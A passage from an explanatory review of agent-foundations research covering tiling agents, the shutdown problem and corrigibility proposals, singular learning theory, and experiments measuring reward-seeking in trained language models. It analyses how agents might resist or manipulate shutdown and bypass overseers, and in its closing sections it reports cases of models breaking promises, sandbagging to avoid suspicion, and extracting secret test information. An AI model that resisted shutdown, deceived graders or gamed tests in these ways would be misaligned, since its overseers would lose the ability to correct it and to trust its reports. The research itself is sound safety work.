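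An agent with problems like this would have a good reason to change itself, so Demski and colleagues assume the agent has none of them. They then prove that a UDT 1.0 agent doesn't strictly prefer to rewrite itself. The agent needs to know only the rule by which it will choose later, not the choices themselves, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle. But they assume that each rewrite changes the agent's response to only one observation. They also assume that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it knew the choice, which they compare to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move.

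The theorem therefore comes close to assuming the trust it is supposed to explain. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the last assumption by allowing the agent's estimate to fall short, as long as the average shortfall shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

Combining UDT with logical induction is the obvious next step, but the two work poorly together because UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Suppose a perfect predictor looks at a distant digit of pi. If it is odd, she asks the agent for $10. If it is even, she gives the agent $100, but only if it would have paid had the digit been odd. An agent that starts out 50% sure that the digit is odd expects to gain $45 from a policy of paying. But a new inductor might start out 95% sure, for no good reason. Paying is worthwhile only if this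 probability is below 10/11, or about 91%, so an agent using that inductor would refuse. Demski and colleagues suggest extra conditions that might fix this, but have not proved that they work.

### Payor's lemma

Another possible replacement for Löb's theorem is Payor's lemma. If T proves □(□P → P) → P, the lemma implies that T proves P.

The proof needs no self-referential sentence. If P is true, then □P → P is true. So if T proves P, it also proves □P → P, and by the lemma's assumption P is true. This reasoning works inside T, so T proves □P → P. T can also prove that it proves this, which gives □(□P → P), and the assumption then gives P.

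Here □P means "belief" in P, and □(□P → P) means "trust" that this belief is reliable. By Löb's theorem, a system that has this trust already believes P. By Payor's lemma, a system believes P if it can prove that this trust implies P. Payor's lemma suits agents that are deciding whether to cooperate, because each can make its cooperation depend on trust in the group.

According to GreaterWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, the lemma might extend to probabilities, unlike Löb's theorem. Programs that read each other's code could then cooperate without being certain what the others will do. This would help less with successors, because trusting a successor doesn't make its actions safe, whereas agents can bring about cooperation by trusting one another. Löb's theorem also holds in every system of axioms to which the ordinary lemma applies, so the original obstacle remains.

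### Do practical systems face the obstacle?

Many people see all this as an artefact of formal logic, since no important AI system chooses its actions by proving theorems about them. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an idealised program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Practical coding agents instead try out changes and keep the ones that do well on software engineering benchmarks, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from modifying themselves.

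Reasoners with limited abilities escape the Löbian obstacle because they accept evidence that falls short of proof, as people do when they trust a doctor. Their limited computing power does not explain the escape, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. The objection is therefore right that the Löbian obstacle gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to have trouble improving itself.

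But tests don't solve the problem of judging a successor. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score on a coding benchmark doesn't reliably indicate its potential for further self-improvement. Researchers can check that potential by building the agent's descendants and testing them too. They would find it much harder to test whether a line of agents will keep its goals once it is smarter than the people running the tests.

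Small risks also add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving an agent's goals, and nobody corrects the failures, the goals survive 1,000 rewrites only about 37% of the time. For a 90% chance of surviving a billion rewrites, the risk from each would have to be about one in ten billion. Some researchers think only formal proofs could give that much confidence. This argument is strong if an agent will rewrite itself that often with nobody checking, but much weaker if there are only a few dozen rewrites and people can examine each one.

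Designers might also avoid much of the problem by keeping the learning algorithm fixed. The system could become very capable by learning more, without having to approve a new design. Designers would still need evidence that its goals stay the same as it learns, and the approach would stop working once someone let the system design its own replacement.

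## Models of control: correction and shutdown

People could tolerate more doubt about an agent's goals if they could always correct the agent later. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proposes that a corrigible agent should accept correction without resistance or manipulation. It should also repair its safety measures if they break, or at least report the failure, and build only successors that people can correct.

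An agent that maximises expected utility usually has a reason to resist correction. If its goal is to make paperclips and people plan to change that goal, it expects fewer paperclips after the change. It may understand that its makers intended a different goal, but its current goal gives it no reason to adopt that one.

Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that has no incentive to deceive people or block its off switch than add penalties for doing so. They think a penalized agent would still gain by misleading people, and so would look for methods that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread.

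### The shutdown problem

To make the question precise, Soares and colleagues study an agent with a shutdown button. They want a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds successors and subsystems only if they obey the button too.
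5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The simplest attempt gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed utility for shutting down if someone does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90% by doing slightly worse work, worth 9. The table shows the expected utility of each option.

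| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves its shutdown button alone only if it values shutting down about as much as working. If it values shutdown too much and can't reach the button, it might do harm to alarm people into pressing it.

The balance is also hard to maintain. If the agent finds a way to make its work worth 30 while shutdown is still worth 10, leaving the button alone is worth 20 and preventing a press is worth 27.1.

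### Compensating the agent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. A capable system would try to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent instead. Soares and colleagues analyse a version that adjusts the compensation for shutdown to match whatever the agent would otherwise have expected:

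U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if someone does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

U_N is the normal goal, U_S rewards a proper shutdown, and a is what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The term f(a) makes the expected utility of a equal to E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not someone presses the button. The agent therefore won't do even slightly worse work to change the chance of a press. It shuts down when someone presses the button, and until then it acts exactly like an agent that has the normal goal and is certain nobody will press it.

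Such an agent has no reason to keep its successors under control. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the code that stops the machines when the button is pressed would raise utility in normal operation by 1. If someone then pressed the button, the machines would keep running, lowering U_S by 1,000. But f(a) rises by 1,001 to keep the pressed and unpressed cases equal in value, so the agent gains 1 in either case and leaves out the code.

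The agent may also press the button to avoid bad news. Suppose a coin toss gives it a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the agent therefore builds the arm. In a more complicated world, it might commit to doing something destructive whenever its plans went badly, so that people would shut it down.

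Soares and colleagues think a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem with bad news, but they consider the problem with successors harder because the compensation itself causes it. Armstrong's own version avoids it, but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a safety layer that gives an agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts, and proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, outside forces may be strong enough to break the layer.

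### The off-switch game

Utility indifference at best makes an agent neutral about its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for a reason an agent would want to keep the switch. Their robot wants what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

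Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

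The benefit comes entirely from the information in her decision. If she pressed the switch at random with probability one half, deferring would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

If she errs with probability e in either direction, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

which beats switching off as long as she errs less than about 43% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more realistically, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. If β is 5, she wrongly stops the good action 12% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one less than 2% of the time, and deferring is worth about 5.1.

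A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring. Acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10(1 − e), where e is the chance of human error, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch whenever e is above zero. This is sometimes the right choice, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, under several models of human error, a robot will keep its switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

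The agent also has to be uncertain about what the human wants, not just about how to achieve a fixed goal. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises the inner satisfaction of all humans. It might run experiments to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It would not treat a press of the switch as evidence that satisfaction was the wrong goal. The off-switch game avoids this problem only by assuming that the robot's goal is already the human's true utility, whatever that turns out to be.

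### Why useful agents care about the button

Thornley (2024) proves three theorems in *The shutdown problem* that apply to more than expected-utility maximisers. The first concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. Suppose the agent has transitive preferences that don't depend on which other options are available, thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of better outcomes, and doesn't care in itself whether it manipulates the button. Given one further technical condition, the agent will always try to prevent a press if it prefers to keep running, and to cause one if it prefers to shut down.

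An agent could still be safe if it had no preference between running and stopping. Thornley's second theorem shows that such indifference is rare if the agent's preferences are complete as well as transitive. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one, because if it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 4, it must prefer a long life with 5 to that short life. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 pairs.

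According to the remaining theorem, more patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown. To be useful, an agent should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. But if it is indifferent between being shut down tomorrow and running tomorrow without discovering anything, it will give up the 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

Training the agent to dislike manipulating the button would violate one of the first theorem's conditions. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result, since an agent can also use misleading arguments, promises or a decoy button to keep people from pressing the real one. The dislike might cover only the methods that came up in training, or be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain.

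In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares what people want may also object to ignoring it. Thorstad concludes that, without further assumptions about the agent's beliefs and values, the theorem gives little reason to expect a catastrophe.

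He is right that the theorem alone doesn't predict disaster. But his reply relies on the agent caring about human preferences or about the harm people warn it about. Thornley wants a safeguard in case training fails to make the agent care. An agent that wants only paperclips would treat a request to stop mainly as a warning that someone may soon press the shutdown button.

### Not comparing long lives with short ones

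The second and third theorems assume complete preferences, so in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have incomplete ones. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent. A POST agent might prefer more paperclips to fewer between two lives of equal length, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, however many paperclips either contains. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so having no preference between two lives means choosing between them at random.

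This doesn't mean the agent will resist shutdown at random. A competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so each of its options gives every length some probability. Thornley proves that, under plausible further conditions, it will compare two such options one length at a time. In his example, people want to shut down a paperclip-making agent, and resisting would use resources worth one paperclip.

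| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Chance of two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists the shutdown. A POST agent allows it, because doing so yields more paperclips whether the agent runs for one step or two, and the agent ignores how its choice changes the chance of running longer. The proposal's main attraction is that this works even though the agent's goal is badly wrong.

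The agent also has to be able to invest. Suppose one plan earns its user $1 immediately, and another earns nothing at first but $3 if the agent runs for a second step. The immediate plan is better if the agent runs for one step and the investment is better if it runs for two, so comparing the plans at each run length doesn't determine which to choose. Thornley adds conditions under which the agent sums its utilities across all possible run lengths, without weighting them by probability. If a dollar is worth the same at each length, the immediate plan scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

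The proposal also has gaps. The agent might happen to build its factory on top of the only shutdown button, though having several separate buttons would make this unlikely. It might also build new agents that resist shutdown. Thornley expects it to make copies of itself instead, which would also be neutral about shutdown, because making a capable agent with different preferences would probably require a training process and give the first agent an alignment problem of its own. This argument is plausible for neural networks but hasn't been proved.

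The case is harder if surviving an attempted shutdown would give the agent evidence that it is powerful. Suppose it would then expect to make 10 paperclips instead of 2 in a two-step life. Under the adding-up rule, resisting now scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so the agent would resist. Thornley answers that surviving after only a token effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist with very few resources and almost certainly fail.

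### Training agents to be neutral

The training method uses a reward function called DReST, which gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can only vary how long it runs by choosing at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), on simple agents that collected coins in small grids. The agents learned to collect coins effectively within each length of time and to choose between lengths at random.

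Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested the models in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. The authors' summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice |
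|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Qwen, after | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Llama, before | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Llama, after | 0.23 | 0.00 |

This is a large improvement in a setting the models had not trained on, but it falls well short of the theory, in which a neutral agent never gives anything up to influence shutdown. A system that did so 30% of the time would not be safe to rely on.

The same method made the grid agents 11% or 18% more useful than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the learning algorithm. But as Thorstad points out, this measure compares an agent's performance only with the best possible for each length of life. In one grid, a button gives the agent three more steps, enough to reach more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press it every time, while a neutral one presses it about half the time and still counts as perfectly useful. The loss has no upper limit,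 because the longer life could put any number of coins within reach. Whether the training is worth this loss depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it, which we can't learn from the theory.

### Putting obedience first

Other designs keep complete preferences but rank obedience above the task. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate goals, in order of priority: defer to people, keep its off switch accessible, tell the truth, limit its side effects and do its task. Nayebi proves limits on how often the agent will violate the safety goals, assuming that it has learned each goal to within a small error and plans almost optimally. The proof therefore doesn't address how to get the right goals into the system, which is the step that worries many alignment researchers. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure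 can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible.

It is also hard to decide how strongly an agent should put obedience before its task. If the penalty for disobeying is 100 times the value of the whole task, an agent will accept any plan with less than a 1% chance of disobedience when it cannot complete the task otherwise. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by Benavoli and colleagues, uses utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Soares and colleagues had warned against giving shutdown priority over everything else, because an agent might then use enormous resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, adds that Benavoli's solution works only if the systems around the agent can cope when it suddenly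 stops.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, proposes giving an agent the primary goal of being switched off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that such an agent would act as a tripwire, because if it worked out how to escape human control, it would shut itself down and do no harm. The agent could manipulate or frighten people into switching it off, a danger listed in the first table, but *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this is less serious than it sounds.

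An agent may also accept some kinds of correction more readily than others. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) models a robot built to preserve people's power to pursue their own goals. In some settings, the robot keeps a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it.

### When the agent knows more than its overseer

Thornley's theorems and the failures of utility indifference apply at any level of capability, because they follow from the agent's preferences. A more intelligent agent would only have more ways to act on those preferences. The argument for deference in the off-switch game is more fragile, since it requires the human to know something the robot doesn't.

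Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, and the robot has become more confident that its action is worth +10 rather than −20. If it assigns probability p to +10, acting is worth 30p − 20 and deferring to the human is worth 11p − 2. Acting is better once p exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. If the human errs only 1% of the time, the threshold is about 99.5%. A superintelligence that learns quickly could pass either threshold on many questions. People benefit on average from being overruled if its confidence is justified, but if it is mistaken about what they want, they can no longer correct it.

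An agent can have a reason to bypass people even if they never make mistakes. Suppose an agent and a user want the same thing, and the agent is considering a software update. Only the agent knows whether the update is stable, and only the user knows whether the files are backed up. There is a 50% chance that the update is stable and, independently, a 50% chance that there is a backup. The update is worth 10, unless it is unstable and there is no backup, in which case it is worth −20. If the agent always asks, a user without a backup refuses, because as far as they can tell the update is worth −5 on average. Always asking therefore yields an average of 5. The best policy is to install stable updates without asking and ask only about unstable ones, which raises the average to 7.5 but bypasses the user half the time.

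The agent could also get 7.5 by always asking, if it could tell the user that an update was stable and the user believed it. That is easy for one fact about an update, but much harder if the agent's reasons are too complicated for people to follow or people can't tell whether the agent is honest. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies such games, in which the players have private information. It warns that avoiding shutdown can be worrying even when it maximises payoffs in the game, because the payoffs may leave out some of what people care about.

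POST does better here because it doesn't require the overseer to be well informed. In the ordinary case, however capable the agent is, it will allow shutdown if resisting would use any resources at all. But for the case where survival is evidence of power, Thornley's answer assumes that resisting with few resources rarely works. That is doubtful for a superintelligence, though reasonable for an agent that people can easily overpower.

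*The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists designing an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. It contrasts this with Paul Christiano's more hopeful view that corrigibility is a broad, self-correcting target, so training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly reach it. No result yet shows whether he is right.

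## From idealised agents to trained neural networks

Christiano's hope for corrigibility concerns what training does to a neural network, while the theorems about shutdown assume an agent whose preferences someone has already specified. Companies choose data and a reward rather than specifying preferences. They let an algorithm adjust billions of numbers to improve the score, then study how the resulting network behaves. Applying a theorem about ideal agents to such a network requires showing that the network meets the theorem's conditions, or explaining what kind of agent training tends to produce.

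### Are language models agents?

A language model that has only learned to predict text is a poor example of an agent. It can continue a story about a saint or a swindler equally well, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it prefers either ending. In "Agent foundations: not really math, not really science", a 2025 LessWrong post, Altair writes that he can't usefully experiment on existing AI models because they don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand.

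The objection is weaker for models trained further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and then connected to tools. A coding agent, for example, reads files, runs tests and tries something else when the tests fail. Describing it as pursuing a goal is useful, at least until the task ends. But it may still lack much of what the theorems assume, such as a utility function that stays the same across prompts.

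How much this matters depends on the theorem. Richens and colleagues' result about world models requires an agent to succeed at many long goals in a suitable environment, so it would apply to a language model that did this well enough, regardless of its internal workings. Turner and colleagues' results on power-seeking also need an assumption about which goals a system is likely to have, which only a theory of training could supply.

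One critic of Altair's post observed that people behave like ideal agents in some respects and not in others. He thought that working out which aspects of thinking fit the ideal and which don't might be the most important thing agent foundations could do for AI safety, and asked whether anyone was trying to do it.

### The dispute over experiments

Altair contrasts his field with ordinary science, where a chemist, for example, observes a phenomenon and looks for the laws behind it. In AI, he argues, researchers already know the laws, namely the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know which phenomena will follow, such as what fraction of AI systems would show instrumental convergence. He thinks they need to understand the information they already have, so he reads mathematics and tries to prove theorems.

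His model is the theory of computation. In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, Alan Turing worked out what computers could and could not do, apparently without needing experiments. Much of the theory of quantum computing also came before the machines.

The critic replied that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Computation may be unusual in having so neat a definition. Theorists can also test their ideas on humans and on AI models, which are cheap to run. If a theory has no consequences for either, it is hard to see why it would hold for the first dangerous systems. Another reader compared agent foundations to string theory, because both study extremes that nobody can observe, and asked for one testable prediction about current or near-future systems.

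Even the example of Turing supports Altair less than it seems to. Altair suggested that Turing wanted to build better computers, but readers pointed out that Turing was solving a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. The theory became useful for engineering later, which fits the critic's point about selective memory.

Altair answered that he constantly checks his assumptions against reality, and that he has no finished theory to test yet. He had been working for a little over three years and thought he might need several more. He aims for a theory that makes testable predictions about current systems. Another defender listed ideas that began as pure reasoning, including Einstein's thought experiments and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genetic material would be an "aperiodic crystal". The critic accepted the examples but said that people came to trust these ideas only after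 experiments confirmed them.

The critic is right that a proof can't show that its assumptions fit the world. Altair's reply is reasonable for one researcher early in a project, but less convincing for a field whose main agenda dates from 2014. Still, the charge that the work yields no testable predictions is too strong. Richens and colleagues measured a consequence of their theorem. In the discussion of Altair's post, one researcher reported having predicted that language models without special training would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's universal distribution. Tests apparently supported this, though the researcher called the evidence very loose.

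### Pretraining as approximate universal prediction

That prediction came from the argument, also made by Genewein and colleagues, that pretraining a language model approximates Solomonoff's method. In pretraining, the network assigns a probability p to the word that actually comes next, and its loss is log(1/p). Training adjusts the network to minimise the average loss.

Suppose half the training sequences come from a fair coin and the other half from a coin that always lands heads. After three heads in a row, a Bayesian who knew this would be 8/9 sure of the second coin, and would give another head a probability of 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 94%. This prediction also has the lowest average loss, so training pushes the network towards it without anyone having to give the network a list of hypotheses or program it to use Bayes' rule.

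The best predictor of data from a vast range of processes has to weigh a vast range of explanations, as Solomonoff's does. Text from the internet records many processes, so Genewein and colleagues suggest seeing pretraining as universal prediction that has limited resources and improves with scale. They also cite work showing that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. Engineers would then add search and planning to get a general agent.

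Genewein and colleagues call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They depend on the network being large and flexible enough to represent a nearly ideal predictor, and on the training algorithm being able to find that predictor. Nobody knows how closely the software around today's AI agents matches AIXI's planning, or how far reinforcement learning teaches a model to plan on its own.

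Another gap is the choice of prior. Solomonoff's learner favours short programs, while a network learns from whatever mixture of processes produced its training data. In the coin example, an ideal predictor for the training data would still give tails a 50% chance after 20 tails in a row, because no training sequence came from a coin that always lands tails. Solomonoff's learner would have switched to "always tails" long before then. A real network might do either, since its training loss doesn't measure its predictions in cases that never came up. This is the most serious gap for safety, because the theory covers average performance on familiar data, while the safety concern is how a system behaves in unfamiliar situations.

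Even a complete argument that language models are good universal predictors would cover only the prediction half of AIXI. The incentive to seize the reward channel comes from AIXI's planning equation, so such an argument would not be evidence that language models have this incentive.

### Singular learning theory

Many different settings of a network's parameters can fit the same data. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, addresses which of them learning will favour. It applies to a Bayesian learner that spreads its belief over all possible settings. For the settings around a particular solution, the theory defines a free energy, which for large n is approximately

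F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training samples, L is the solution's average loss per sample, and log is the natural logarithm. The learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the parameters have to be set. The total probability the learner assigns to a solution is proportional to e^(−F), so the learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy.

More exactly, the share of parameter settings around a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets smaller. Suppose a single parameter w has a best value of 0. If the loss is w², making ε 100 times smaller leaves a tenth of the original range, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near 0 and about a third of the range remains, so λ is 1/4. Solutions with a low λ are simple in the sense that their parameters need less precision.

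Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and a λ of 50, while B has a loss of 0.012 and a λ of 10. A fits the data better, but B is simpler.

| Training samples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 561 | 212 | B |
| 240,000 | 3,019 | 3,004 | B |
| 260,000 | 3,223 | 3,245 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 12,138 | A |

The two are equal when 0.002n = 40 log n, at about 248,000 samples. At 240,000 samples the learner favours B by more than a million to one, but at 260,000 it favours A by more than a billion to one. So a modest amount of extra data can make a learner replace one way of solving a task with another, even when the objective stays the same. A safety test run before the change would provide little information about A.

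Researchers have seen a similar pattern in a network trained with reinforcement learning in a small grid world. Its shortfall from the best possible reward dropped in sudden steps, while its estimated learning coefficient rose.

If two solutions have the same loss, the learner's preference between them depends only on λ. Suppose one network does what its developers intend, another does whatever its grading system scores highly, and both have the same loss throughout training. If λ is 12 for the first and 10 for the second, the learner favours the second by n² to 1, which is a million to one after only 1,000 samples. More data of the same kind would make these odds worse. Nobody knows which network would actually have the lower λ, and it could easily be the first.

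The theory's main weakness as a guide to AI systems is that it assumes Bayesian updating, while engineers train networks by gradient descent. Gradient descent follows a single path through the possible settings and may never reach the solution that Bayesian updating would favour. For large networks, researchers can also only estimate λ. The formula ranks solutions by how they perform on the training data, so researchers still have to find out how the favoured solution behaves on other inputs.

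### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

Reinforcement learning matters more than pretraining for questions about goals, because it rewards a model for what its actions achieve. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes its effect as a kind of selection, in which a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that the behaviour it produces gets the pattern selected. How common a pattern ends up also depends on how likely it was at the start, much as a Bayesian's conclusion depends on the prior.

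Trying to please the grader could spread widely because it can earn reward in any environment that has a grader, while a special trick works in only one. Suppose training consists of 100 rounds, and each round multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in that round's environment by 1.1. At the start, pleasing the grader has a thousandth of the weight of each special trick. If all the rounds use one environment, both strategies grow equally, and the trick that works there keeps a thousand times the weight. If the 100 rounds are split evenly among ten environments, the weight of each trick grows 2.6-fold, while the weight of pleasing the grader grows almost 14,000-fold and ends up about five times the weight of each trick.

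*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. The rarer it is at first, the more diverse the environments must be. When initial rarity and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

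Researchers are now trying to measure these pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from several organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested the framework on several training set-ups and models.

If the framework holds up, developers could find and remove the pressure behind a bad trait, which would be better than penalising the trait after it appears. The framework would also give theorists a quantitative way to settle arguments about training, which they have lacked. But researchers can measure how often a trait occurs only if they can recognise it, and that is hard when a model has reason to hide it.

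### Does training make models want reward?

A model whose goal is to please its grader and one whose goal is to do what its developers intend will act the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

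They could not simply tell the model what the grader wanted, because capable models often recognise such statements as tests. They instead trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Each copy learned from roughly 9,200 documents. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

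gap = (how often the first copy uses a style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

where the style is the one that the grader prefers in the first copy's documents. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and a model that follows the users has a negative one. The contrast is necessary because a helpful model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it.

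To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the user, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, they correctly identified from the gaps whom each version had been trained to please.

They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed much less.

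A second experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

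The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it thought the grader rewarded, but a developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the late version was more honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern in a test where the model is pressured to falsify regulatory reports.

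Training a model to cheat also had a large effect. Yudelson and Ivanov rewarded two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, for exploiting flaws in coding tests. The cheating carried over to quite different environments, but the models did not become severely misaligned in other ways, as some models in earlier experiments had. Højmark and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b's gap on one coding style had risen from 33 to 86 points after this training, while Kimi's had risen far less.

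In the dispute over whether trained systems resemble AIXI, Turner had objected that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal. The o3 results suggest that enough reinforcement learning can lead a model to act on what the grader will approve, so his objection may not hold for every model. But they don't show that o3 plans to seize control of its reward, because a model can adjust its behaviour to suit the grader in each task without having any aim that outlasts the task.

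The finding may not apply to every model either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), vigji reported trying to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. Perhaps the effect requires more reinforcement learning than Olmo received, or a different kind. Højmark and colleagues also warn that they can't rule out that some feature of the invented documents favoured one party, and that their results cover only the kinds of task they tested.

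### How earlier predictions have fared

Researchers have now observed several behaviours that people warned about before capable language models existed. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein expected a highly capable reward maximiser to deceive its programmers. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite the testing organisation METR, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about secret tests.

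In 2019 Evan Hubinger and co-authors warned that training could produce a system whose goal matched the intended one only during training. Experimenters later rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right, and kept running right when the experimenters moved the coin.

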